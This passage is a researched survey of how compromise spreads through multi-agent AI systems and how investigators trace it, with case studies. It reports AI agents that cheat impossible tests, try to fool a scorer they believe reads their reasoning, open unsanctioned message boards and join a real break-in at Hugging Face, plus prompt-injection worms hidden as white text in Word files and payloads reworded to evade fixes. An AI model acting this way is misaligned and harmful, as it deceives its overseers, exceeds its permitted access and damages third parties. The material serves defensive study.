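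Few real networks are regular trees. If some nodes have more neighbours than others, counting orders favours the well-connected ones. In one of Shah and Zaman's examples, the count makes a node look four times as likely as its neighbour to be the source, when it is only twice as likely. They correct for this approximately, and handle cycles by assuming the rumour took the shortest routes from each candidate. In simulations on networks such as the US power grid, the method found the source or came within a few hops. That narrows the search in a network of thousands of nodes, but in a system of six agents, every agent may be within a few hops of every other.

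### Arrows, times and several attackers

One-way arrows can make the origin much easier to find. If the five infected agents are part of a one-way chain, only the first can have reached the other four, so its probability of being the source rises from 1/16 to 1. Adding return arrows so that agents can correct each other makes a later attack harder to trace.

Complete infection times would identify the source, because it is the agent infected first. But a log is more likely to record when an agent first did something suspicious, and a carrier may pass on the payload long before that. Partial times may help less than expected. Suppose the investigator of the five-agent line learns only that the first agent in the line was infected last. That rules it out, but the third and fourth agents now each have a 3/8 chance of being the source, so the best guess is no more reliable than before.

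A list of suspects can help more. If only the first and third agents in the line read outside material, the third is the source with probability 6/7. Dong and colleagues found that in searches of this kind, the source is hardest to identify when the suspects form a single connected group.

With several attackers, the method can pick the wrong agent. If attackers start at both ends of the five-agent line, the middle agent gets the highest score, even though it is two hops from either of them. An investigator who disconnected it would leave both attackers in place.

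### Reading a log backwards

Rumour centrality is for investigators who have no record of who sent what and when. Investigators with a log can follow the actual messages. In 2003, Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan built BackTracker, a tool for similar tracing on ordinary computers. It recorded events in which one program or file could affect another, such as a program writing to a file or starting another program.

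The investigator begins with something suspicious, such as an altered file. BackTracker then reads the log from the latest event to the earliest, keeping a list of things that could have contributed. Each item on the list has a cut-off time, and an event is relevant only if it affected the item before then, because anything later could not have mattered. BackTracker adds the source of each relevant event to the list, with the time of the event as the source's cut-off.

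The same procedure works on the seven messages above, numbered in order. Suppose E has gone wrong by the end:

- Message 7 (E→D) went to D, which isn't on the list, so it is irrelevant.
- Message 6 (D→E) adds D, with a cut-off of 6.
- Message 5 (A→C) went to C, which isn't on the list yet.
- Message 4 (C→D) adds C, with a cut-off of 4.
- Message 3 (F→C) adds F.
- Message 2 (A→B) went to B, which isn't on the list yet.
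- Message 1 (B→D) adds B.

The result is B, C, D and F, the same source set for E as before, and A is cleared.

On a real computer, the list can be very long. King and Chen left a machine open to intruders and examined the break-ins. In one case, a day's log contained about 1.2 million events. Tracing backwards reduced these to 9,825, which is still too many to read. Filters reduced them further to 28, from which an administrator could see how the intruder got in.

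One filter ignored the shell's command history file. Each session reads the file when it starts and writes to it when it ends, so every session appears to depend on all the earlier ones. BackTracker also left out events that give an attacker little control, such as a change to a file's last-access time. Filters can hide a real link, so King and Chen expected administrators to run the tool several times with different settings.

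### Every message is a possible cause

The same problem is worse for agents because what a language model writes may depend on anything in its context, so every message an agent has read is a possible cause of every message it sends afterwards. If each agent reads ten new messages before sending one, a message has ten possible direct causes, a hundred two hops back and a thousand three hops back, unless some of these are the same message.

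In a small system, the list of suspects soon grows to include every agent. If the six agents send the same seven messages a second time, B passes on what it heard from A in the first round. D can then pass it to E, so A joins the list and the log can no longer be used to rule out any agent.

BackTracker's filters don't transfer well to agents. King and Chen could ignore whole types of event, such as changes to a file's access time, because these rarely let an intruder do anything. But any text that reaches a language model might contain an instruction, including a search result or a comment in a file. Ignoring an agent's memory file would be a mistake, even though the agent reads and writes it in every session, much like the file of past commands that BackTracker ignores. In the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, the payload spread best from a file that the agent loaded at startup.

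### Tags, labels and replays

Investigators can get more out of a log if the system records where messages come from, or if they can run part of it again. There are three common approaches, and they provide different kinds of evidence:

| Approach | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed origin tag on each message | Which agent's key signed the message, and that nobody has altered it since | Where the agent got the content, and whether the agent was compromised |
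| Information-flow labels | Which sources could not have influenced a message | Which of the remaining sources did influence it |
| Replay with one message removed | Whether the message made a difference to its reader | Where its content came from, and whether anyone intended harm |

An origin tag stops an attacker from forging a message in another agent's name. It doesn't help much if the attacker has compromised that agent, because the agent will sign whatever it sends. If C rewords an instruction from F and sends it to D, the tag correctly names C, and the investigator has to look at C's inputs to find F.

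Information-flow labels follow content through the system. When C reads a message from F, everything C writes afterwards carries F's label as well as C's own. The labels record possible influence as messages are sent, whereas BackTracker reconstructs it afterwards. In the seven-message example, D's message to E carries the labels of B, C, D and F. Because A's label is missing, A cannot have influenced E, provided that the labels cover every channel. A label that is present shows only that influence was possible, and after a second round of messages every label is present. A developer could slow this build-up of labels by clearing an agent's context between tasks, or by giving outside material to a separate agent that returns only a number or a yes-or-no answer.

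Only a replay tests whether a message made a difference. The investigator restores D's context, removes C's message and runs D again. Ordinary software can be replayed exactly, and security researchers were using experiments to investigate break-ins long before language models. *Isolating Intrusions by Automatic Experiments* (Neuhaus and Zeller, 2006) is one example, and *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* combined replay with a system for restoring damaged files.

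A language model's output is usually partly random, so a single replay is weak evidence. If D goes wrong in 18 of 20 runs with C's message and in 3 of 20 without it, the message clearly mattered, but D also sometimes goes wrong for other reasons. Replacing the message with a clean version is a better test than deleting it, because deletion can itself cause a failure if D needed the legitimate part. The investigator also needs a record of what D's tools returned, because a web page or database they read may have changed since.

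Removing one message at a time can also misidentify the cause. If B and C both sent D the payload and one copy was enough, D still goes wrong when either message is removed, so neither sender appears responsible. If D needed both copies, removing either one prevents the error, and each sender appears fully responsible. Testing combinations of messages solves this, but with ten messages there are 1,023 combinations to test. Even a clear result covers only one hop, so an investigator who shows that C's message misled D then has to repeat the test on C.

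### Blame for a failed task

Developers have a similar problem when a multi-agent system simply gets a task wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems. Each log is labelled with the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

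Three experts labeled the logs by reading them and judging what a correction would have done. This took 84 hours in total, and nobody reran the tasks to check the labels. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels at first, and settled those by discussion.

When GPT-4o read each of the benchmark's logs all at once, it named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time. It was better at finding the exact step when it read the log one step at a time, but was still right only 14.2 percent of the time. On logs from automatically designed systems, some of the methods did worse than a random guess, which finds the step 19 percent of the time. On the longest logs, accuracy on the exact step was close to zero.

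Newer methods first work out how the steps depend on one another. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the final failure backwards to find earlier steps that fed into it, then follow the errors forwards to separate the step that introduced a mistake from those that repeated it. They also look for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Finally, a language model judges which correction would have saved the task. Using GPT-4o, they found the right agent in 74.1 percent of the 58 logs from a hand-built system and the right step in 32.8 percent. On the 126 logs from automatically designed systems, the figures were 66.7 and 50.0 percent.

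*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method and reports higher figures across all 184 logs, with the right agent identified in 72.3 percent and the right step in 52.7 percent. Part of the improvement comes from using a newer language model, GLM-5.2. Given the whole log at once, without DeFA, the same model identified the right agent in 62.5 percent of logs and the exact step in only 17.9 percent. However, it came within three steps in 68.5 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for DeFA. The dependency graph therefore helps mainly with picking the exact step from a few neighbouring ones.

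Scores on later benchmarks can be misleading. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. The labels are more dependable than expert opinion because the experimenters know where they put the error. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the errors were easy to spot without tracing. In two of the systems, a simple classifier that looked at each step's reasoning in isolation found 95 to 100 percent of the faulty steps. In one of them, the log contained no reasoning after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning identified the faulty step 99.7 percent of the time.

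Models that Xu and Gao trained on that system's labels scored almost 100 percent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the later steps also contained reasoning. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. DeFA used untrained models to identify the exact step in 80.3 percent of a sample from Who&When Pro, so this flaw may not have affected its result much. That result is still weaker evidence of tracing ability than the lower score on the original logs.

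Asking for a single culprit may also be too strict. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several reasonable explanations. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) handles this uncertainty statistically. According to *RecordRoute* (2026), the method returns a region of the log instead of one step. It uses past failures to make the region large enough to contain the decisive error at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. This works if new failures resemble past ones, but an attacker has a strong incentive to make them different.

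Tracing a failure to an agent doesn't show that anyone attacked it. The original Who&When logs come from runs without attackers. In one of them, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, but a second agent overlooked a film when comparing two lists, so the final count was five instead of six. Deng and colleagues correctly traced the failure to the second agent, which had made an innocent mistake. Even if a method always found the decisive error, investigators would need other evidence, such as a planted instruction in the agent's context, to show that someone caused the error deliberately.

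An attack can also succeed without leaving a failed task to explain, as when an agent completes its task but also quietly sends customer records to an attacker. Benchmark logs may also leave out the evidence an attack investigation needs most. Who&When records what agents wrote, whereas another benchmark, TraceElephant, also includes the context each agent saw at every step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

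### Requests in a trusted agent's name

A complete log may still not show where a request started. Suppose an outsider gets agent F to ask for a customer list. F passes the request to agent C, C passes it to agent D, and D asks the company's database. The database checks D's credentials, sends the list and records that D asked for it. The entry looks normal because D had permission to ask, and nothing in it shows that the request came through F.

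*ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, a security specialist, demonstrated such chains. A planted instruction enters one component and is passed on as an ordinary work request. The receiving component may check the request less strictly than outside input because it comes from a trusted component. The danger is greatest where agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, because an MCP server may hold passwords and have access to internal services. The chain can carry out the attack even while every component is doing its normal job.

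Antipov advises treating messages from other agents as untrusted and requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions. For tracing, the request should also carry its history, so that the database records that D made the request on behalf of C, which was acting for F. Each agent would have to sign its own part of the history, or a compromised agent could invent the earlier parts.

Even a perfect history of requesters may miss a prompt injection. Suppose an employee asks A to summarise a web page, and the page contains an instruction to fetch the customer list. If A obeys, the history correctly shows that A was working for the employee. It doesn't name the page's author, who never logged in or asked for anything. To find the page, the investigator needs a record of what A had read before it requested the list, which information-flow labels provide.

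### Logs split between organisations

All of these methods assume that one investigator can read the whole log. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge. They warn that interactions between organisations' agents can produce failures that no single organisation can control.

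Suppose one company runs D and E, and a supplier runs A, B, C and F. The company discovers that E has gone wrong. Its log shows that D wrote to E, and that B and C had written to D earlier, but not who had written to B and C. The supplier's log shows that F wrote to C before C wrote to D, but the supplier doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. F comes under suspicion only if the two combine their records.

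To join their logs, the company and the supplier need a way to match each message sent with the same message received, such as a shared message number. *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* (King, Mao and colleagues) extended backward tracing to several computers, but when the computers belong to different organisations, the owners also have to cooperate. The supplier may not want to hand over messages that contain its other customers' data. It could instead tell the company only which of its agents could have influenced C before C wrote to D. The answer is F, which is all the company needs to continue the trace.

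The company then has to rely on the supplier's account, though the supplier may be liable for the damage and the attacker may have altered the supplier's log. Organisations that work under shared rules can prepare by agreeing on how long to keep logs and by regularly depositing digital fingerprints of them with a third party, so that later changes are detectable. On public infrastructure, the sender may be an agent whose owner nobody can identify, in which case the trace ends at the first message it sent.

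## Channels that the communication graph leaves out

A trace can also end too early inside a single organisation, even if the log contains every message. An agent may pick up a payload from a note another agent saved days earlier, a configuration file it loads at startup, a document, a software package or a tool description. A communication graph whose only nodes are agents omits these sources.

Matsuoka adds two channels, skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) and hooks (commands that an agent's software runs automatically at set moments). If thousands of agents load the same skill, a payload in it reaches all of them without any agent contacting another. The payload may also lie dormant until a certain email or document activates it, and whoever sends that email might not have planted the payload. An investigator who traces the harm only to the email would then miss the payload's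 origin, and deleting the email would leave the payload in place.

### Adding stores to the graph

A store is anything that keeps content for an agent to read later, such as a file, a shared memory or a code repository. Repairing the graph means adding a node for each store, with an arrow to the store from each agent that writes to it and an arrow from the store to each agent that reads it. Outsiders who can write to the store, such as the publisher of a package, need nodes too.

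Adding one store can let many more agents reach each other. The six-agent system has 30 possible sender-receiver pairs, counting each direction separately, and in 13 of them the sender can reach the receiver. Suppose D saves its finished reports in a folder, and A searches that folder the next time it gathers material. The folder adds only two arrows, but they close a loop from D back to A and raise the number of connected pairs from 13 to 25. The other agents still can't reach F. If all six agents read and write a shared memory, every agent can reach every other.

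A direct arrow from D to A would give the same list of possible victims, but it would leave the folder out of the diagram, and an operator has to inspect and clean the folder. A store can't refuse or reword a payload. It stays contaminated until someone cleans it, so its recovery rate in the epidemic models is zero until then.

How an agent comes to read a store also matters. Some files enter an agent's context automatically, while others are read only if the agent chooses to open them. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the payload spread best from a file loaded at startup. Agents can also create their own channels, as OpenAI's agents did with unsanctioned message boards, so an operator can't be sure that the list of stores is complete.

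### Giving each session its own copy

An agent that loses its context when a session ends starts the next one with only what its software and files supply, so each session should have its own node. Two sessions of the same agent are linked only if the later one reads something the earlier one left behind. This removes false links as well as adding missing ones. For example, if C read a payload on Monday, saved nothing and started afresh on Tuesday, the graph has no path from Monday's session to Tuesday's.

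Stores need copies for the same reason, with a new one for each write. An arrow leads from the old copy to the new one if the writer edits the old text, but not if the writer replaces the whole text.

With these additions, a path can link two agents that never existed at the same time:

| Time | Event | Arrows added |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | F reads a poisoned web page and saves a note in a shared file | F's Monday session → version 1 |
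| Tuesday morning | C opens the file and adds a line | version 1 → C's Tuesday session, C's Tuesday session → version 2, version 1 → version 2 |
| Tuesday evening | The operator deletes F | none |
| Wednesday | The operator creates a new agent, G, which loads the file at startup | version 2 → G's Wednesday session |

F was gone before G existed, so they could not have exchanged messages, and a graph of the agents running on any one day would include at most one of them. The repaired graph has a path from F through both versions of the file to G. Each arrow points forward in time, so the trace-back theorem applies, with F on the list of attackers.

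C also wrote to the file before G read it, so C could also be the origin. The investigator can rule out C as the one who planted the note by comparing the two versions, because the note was already in version 1. If the system kept only the latest version, the file's record might list C as the last writer, and the investigator might suspect C even though it is honest. If C had overwritten the whole file on Tuesday without reading it first, the file would no longer link F to G, and G's infection would need another explanation.

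### A worm that waits for a scheduled reading

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* tested a spread of this kind on working software. The attacker could only put text where an agent would come across it, such as a group chat or a document, and had no access to the agent's files. The attack relied on a habit of many personal agents, whose software rereads a file of pending tasks at regular intervals to see whether there is anything to do. It had five steps:

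1. An agent reads the attacker's text.
2. It saves the text, or its own version of it, in a file that lasts beyond the session.
3. The software later loads that file into the agent's context on schedule.
4. The agent posts a message containing the payload in a shared channel.
5. Another agent reads the message and goes through the same steps.

Days may pass between the write and the reading, so a filter that checks each turn separately can miss the connection.

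To find suitable files, the researchers wrote a program that reads an agent framework's source code and follows stored content to the places where it enters the model's context. In three open-source frameworks, which they left unnamed while the maintainers worked on fixes, the program found 31 stores that an attack could use. Content from 26 of them entered the context in the user's prompt, and content from the other five entered in the system prompt. Agents obeyed payloads in the user prompt more often, perhaps because they took them for direct requests, but the paper gives the two rates only as "high" and "lower".

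The researchers also used language models to rewrite payloads so they would survive being summarised. One model proposed a payload, another summarised or paraphrased it as an agent might, and a third judged whether it would still work. The rewritten payloads kept more of their effect, though again the paper gives no figures. If the method works well, developers can't count on payloads becoming less effective as agents reword them.

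After one message from an ordinary test account, the worm completed all five steps in each framework without further human action. It also crossed from one framework to another through a shared channel. The paper reports chains of three "hops", but it counts each infected agent as a hop, so the payload passed between agents only twice. In a separate test, an infected agent with few permissions got another agent, which could run commands on its computer, to carry out the attacker's instructions.

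These results show that the route exists, but not how often an attack would succeed. Most are yes-or-no entries. The only percentages are for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which complied 100 percent of the time, and the paper doesn't report the number of trials. It concludes that the weakness lies mainly in the software's design, not in any particular model. Two older, small models that always complied are weak evidence for that, because the worm of Zhang and colleagues often failed against Kimi-K2.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads of Papadopoulos and colleagues.

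Removing permissions only partly helped. In one framework, turning off messaging stopped an infected agent from passing the payload on, but the agent stayed infected. If only file writing was turned off, the infection didn't persist, but the agent could still spread it. Turning off both stopped the worm but also prevented much of the agent's useful work.

### A defence based on what an agent has read

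The paper's own defence, RTW-A, keeps track of which content an attacker could have influenced. It labels such content as tainted and applies four rules:

- Agents can't change the files that define their identity and policies. Only a signed update from an administrator can.
- The software won't load a tainted file into the context of an agent that still has permission for high-risk actions.
- An agent's notes go into a holding area. They enter its trusted memory only if they fit a fixed format and come from an allowed source, among other conditions.
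- After reading untrusted material, an agent loses permission for high-risk actions until the software clears its context or an outside check clears the material.

The paper proves that under these rules no payload can be saved, read back and used to drive a high-risk action. If the payload returns through a file, the software refuses to load that file. If it arrives directly from outside, the agent that reads it can no longer do anything that would spread it. The proof assumes that the software controls all of these reads and every high-risk action, that labels stay attached to files across sessions, that the system can tell clean files from untrusted ones at the start, and that a model can't clear its own labels. It doesn't assume that the model can recognise an attack, which is an advantage over warnings and training.

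The researchers tested the defence on one of the three frameworks. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and did not disrupt normal work, but they give no figures for either claim.

The claim about normal work is hard to reconcile with the rules when agents cooperate, because the rules treat messages from other agents as untrusted and sending a message to another agent as a high-risk action. In the six-agent system, A would lose permission to send its findings to B and C after reading a web page. If someone approved that message, B would lose permission to write to D after reading it. The rules allow such approvals, but someone would have to approve nearly every message, and the guarantee would depend on their judgement.

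### A worm made of Word documents

All of those tests took place in closed testbeds. Matsuoka sorts evidence about attacks into four levels: controlled experiments, risky behaviour found in a real product or published file, confirmed incidents in the wild, and conjecture. A worm that Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy made public on 28 July 2026 best fits the second level, because it was a proof of concept that worked on a product millions of people use.

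TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* describes a worm that spreads through Word documents. Måløy hid instructions in a document as white text on a white background. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, ignores formatting, so it read text that the user couldn't see. When a user drafted a quarterly report from the document, Copilot halved the financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the report, without mentioning either. The user didn't have to attach the poisoned document, because Copilot could find it while searching the user's online files for relevant material.

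The worm spread entirely through a model reading and obeying text, without any malicious program. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, each hop needs someone to draft or edit another document with Copilot while the infected file is in its context. Whether such a worm grows depends on how often people reuse documents. If Copilot copied the instructions 60 percent of the time, people would have to use each infected document in more than about 1.7 new ones, on average, for the worm to grow. A one-off memo probably wouldn't be reused that often, but an infected file that people used as a template might be. Joos (2026) mentions the template case in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*.

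A graph of agents and messages would have no arrows here, since no Copilot session sends messages to another. The instructions pass from a document to a session, from that session to a new document, and on to the next session. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, quotes Måløy's explanation that the instructions can keep spreading without the attacker's original document, so deleting it doesn't help once there is a second. An earlier flaw that Måløy found in Copilot linked sessions more directly. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes how a web page could get Copilot to save an unwanted memory, which persisted across the user's sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft has fixed that flaw.

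The Word worm was harder to stop. Måløy reported it on 6 March, and in early April Microsoft released a change that blocked his original wording. He got past that change the same week by rewording the attack. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the model behind Copilot to GPT-5.5, and a day later Måløy had the attack working again, this time with GPT-5.6. Microsoft says it has addressed his findings, but he could still reproduce this type of attack on the day he published.

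Måløy also suggested that documents made with AI should carry a record of their sources and the model's edits. This record would supply the graph's missing arrows from old documents to new ones, though it wouldn't prevent an infection. The software would have to create the record, because when an assistant searches for files on its own, the user may not know which ones it read.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and the coding agents

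Mini Shai-Hulud was a real-world attack that spread as ordinary malware, by infecting packages on npm and PyPI, the public collections from which developers install JavaScript and Python code. VentureBeat reports that on 11 May 2026 the malware published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, and that within 48 hours the campaign had reached 172 packages.

The first wave affected packages with more than 518 million downloads, according to an industry incident roundup described by SC Media (2026). That figure measures the packages' popularity, not the number of infected computers. OpenAI confirmed that the malware had compromised two employees' devices and taken a limited number of credentials. A related wave, known as Miasma, put back doors into 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

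The malware stole passwords and keys from the machines it reached. It also wrote itself into the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and of the code editor VS Code. These settings are stored in the project folder, so they remain after the developer uninstalls the infected package, and they run the malware again when someone opens the project. OpenSourceMalware found that the malware copied one of its settings files into up to fifty branches (parallel versions) of every repository the victim's GitHub account could access. A colleague who downloads one of those branches gets the file too.

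In Claude Code, the malware used a hook that runs a command whenever a session starts. The agent's software runs the command, so the model doesn't have to read or obey anything. Resistance to prompt injection would therefore give no protection, and a detector that scores agents by their messages could miss the attack because the agent might behave normally throughout. In the later wave, at least one planted file, for the coding tool Cursor, contained a standing instruction to the model, so a single attack can spread both through commands the software runs and through instructions the model reads.

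A graph for this case needs nodes for packages, repositories and machines. Its arrows change as the malware spreads, because malware that steals a key can write to every store the key opens. The repository's history may then list an honest developer's account as the author of the malware's change.

Removing those new arrows can do harm if the operator takes the steps in the wrong order. VentureBeat cites the security company Wiz, which found that the malware could wipe the user's home directory if someone revoked the stolen keys before isolating the machine.

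### An agent that looks for other people's models

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described a hostile agent built to run on other people's AI models. Over the summer, the agent's operators had sent their full instructions to a decoy that Symantec's researchers had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the instructions came with about 74 tools. The operators told the model to look for new targets, break into them, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

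Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) explains that the hijacked model does the planning, while the operators' own code scans and breaks into other victims' systems. The agent can reach the model without tricking anyone, because the service is open to the internet or the operators have a stolen key. But the model must still follow the agent's instructions, which included a jailbreak for that purpose. Spread of this kind would therefore depend on both ordinary code and how a model responds to the text it reads. The operators' program sends the instructions afresh to each model it finds, whereas an infected agent passes them on itself, so every hijacked model is an attacker agent in its own right.

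Real operators, not laboratory researchers, sent these instructions, but the case is weaker evidence of spread because the decoy ran none of the tools and so recruited nothing. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's view that the design lets each break-in pay for the next, and notes that Symantec's report doesn't give the number of victims. The researchers have no evidence that anyone has used the agent in large-scale attacks, according to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, but most were scans, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed files, and many may have had nothing to do with this agent.

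Such an agent could recruit many systems. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that SentinelLabs and Censys counted 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models. About half of them could take automated actions as well as generate text. Infobae also reports that sensors run by the security company Zenity Labs recorded three operators taking over exposed AI servers between March and May. One operator directed an attack program at a working French auction site.

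### Tracing and containing a changing system

An attacker's possible victims include the agents its messages reach, directly or through other agents. They also include anyone who later reads a contaminated data store, possibly long after the attacker has gone, and anyone who leaves a model open to the internet, so no operator can list them all in advance.

The trace-back claim becomes less informative when many victims read from the same store. If a hundred agents load the same poisoned skill, all hundred are attacker agents by Zhou and colleagues' definition, because an adversary has tampered with what they load. The claim still holds for any agent they infect, but a trace stops at one of the hundred instead of reaching the skill. If the graph includes the skill and its publisher, all the traces lead to the same origin.

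Cutting message arrows doesn't contain an attack that can also travel through stores. If a detector such as G-Safeguard had removed F's outgoing arrows on Tuesday, G would still have been infected, because the payload was already in the file. To protect G, the operator has to clean the file or stop G from loading it. Cleaning the file may not be enough if C still has the note in its context, since C could write the note back. It is safer to stop the agents that can write to the file, clean the file, and then restart the agents with empty contexts.

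The list of agents may also be out of date before anyone has finished it. Suppose an operator checks one server at 9:00 and another at 10:00. An agent that starts on the first server at 9:10, saves a file and shuts down at 9:40 will be missing from the list. The theorem doesn't require a fixed set of agents, so it can cover this one, but the investigator needs a record of every start, stop, read and write. For models recruited across the internet, no single organisation has such a record.

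Changing membership also affects how long an infection lasts. In Gu and colleagues' model of randomly paired agents, an infection with a transmission probability of 0.3 and a recovery probability of 0.1 levels off at 33 percent of the population. If the operator also replaces a random 10 percent of the agents each round and the new agents start clean, the infection dies out, because replacement works like extra recovery. If half of the new agents instead pick up the payload from a startup file, the infection settles at about 43 percent, so the operator would do better to replace nobody until the file is clean.

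## Compromise with no attacker upstream

Even if an operator records every store, session and package, a trace may not end at an attacker, because there may not have been one. This can happen in three ways:

- One agent makes an honest mistake or decides to break a rule, and others follow it.
- The agents share something, such as a model or an impossible task, that leads each of them to misbehave separately.
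- Someone planted a hidden fault before the agents were in use. In this case there is an attacker, but the attacker is outside the graph, and the agents may all fail at once without infecting one another.

The debates without attackers, in which honest agents swayed one another towards wrong answers, are examples of the first. Rule-breaking can start in the same way. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that form a coalition and pursue a side goal at the expense of the task they share with the other agents. It measures collusion by how far the group's result falls short of the best it could have achieved by cooperating, which doesn't identify the agent that proposed the collusion.

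### How the Hugging Face attack began

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

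The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. OpenAI also set the review's scope, which left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure (Fortune, 2026).

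METR found no sign of an outside attacker. As far as it could tell, the agents had ordinary test instructions to use only the specified flaw. But some tasks were impossible to solve that way, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They could all install software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents might see the folder names. It created a folder and used the name to ask for help with its task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way.

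By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this board. They had soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Much of the activity on the board therefore went into trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI used no such check.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, with different agents contributing different steps:

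- On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone had login credentials.
- On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working credentials on the public internet and posted them.
- Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose files. A second agent reproduced the trick and posted it, and a third set up a place on the board to organise the work.
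- That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 managed to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's coordinators.

About 700 agents joined in. Most of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

Tracing the attack backwards leads to several agents, and no outsider had attacked any of them. PHASEONE10841 looks most like the origin, because it started the board and asked for the credentials. But about five hours earlier, some agents had opened another board that PHASEONE10841 didn't know about. The agents might therefore have met elsewhere if PHASEONE10841 had been removed.

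### Persuasion and separate discovery

The timing suggests that the attack spread by message. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent on 11 July, after one of them confirmed that the malicious dataset worked. Few agents would have found that trick alone. Most of what spread was the means of attack: credentials, working code and assignments.

Most agents seem to have needed little persuading. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. In 97 cases, the reasoning included wanting access to the scorer or information about it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The categories overlap, and METR didn't check the classifications in detail. The results suggest that agents joined because the attack served a goal they already had,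 though posts on the board had been promoting that goal for days.

Some agents pressured others. Several projects needed volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own test result. One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to delay. Another told it that its score was already worthless and that the experiment would help hundreds, and in its reasoning the first agent came to agree. Not every agent that read the board took part. One described the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out.

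OpenAI identified several causes that the agents shared. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to improvise channels when the tool was off. Training then reinforced the habit. The tasks were another shared cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI lists messages between agents as a further cause, in addition to the shared training and tasks.

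Events before July show that agents could arrive at similar behaviour separately. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file. The next day, another agent that needed the same file searched Hugging Face for it, using a login token that someone had left exposed online. In its account, OpenAI mentions no message between the two.

On 6 July, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the messages agents had left there. Two days later, agents were communicating through it again by new methods. The model behind most of the July activity had been in training while an earlier message board was in use, so it could have kept the habit of messaging other agents even if no messages survived. A communication graph would not show that influence.

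METR also followed the spread of personal mailboxes on the July board. One agent made a mailbox folder on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent made one and described it in its reasoning as a new convention, so METR believes it had the idea independently. Later, an agent inspected someone else's mailbox and noted in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. Agents therefore both invented the convention independently and copied it within about a day, and METR could tell the two apart only because it had the agents' reasoning.

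### Messages on a German wiki

In September 2026, Reuters reported that AI agents had also used a public website as a message board. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had been searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit.

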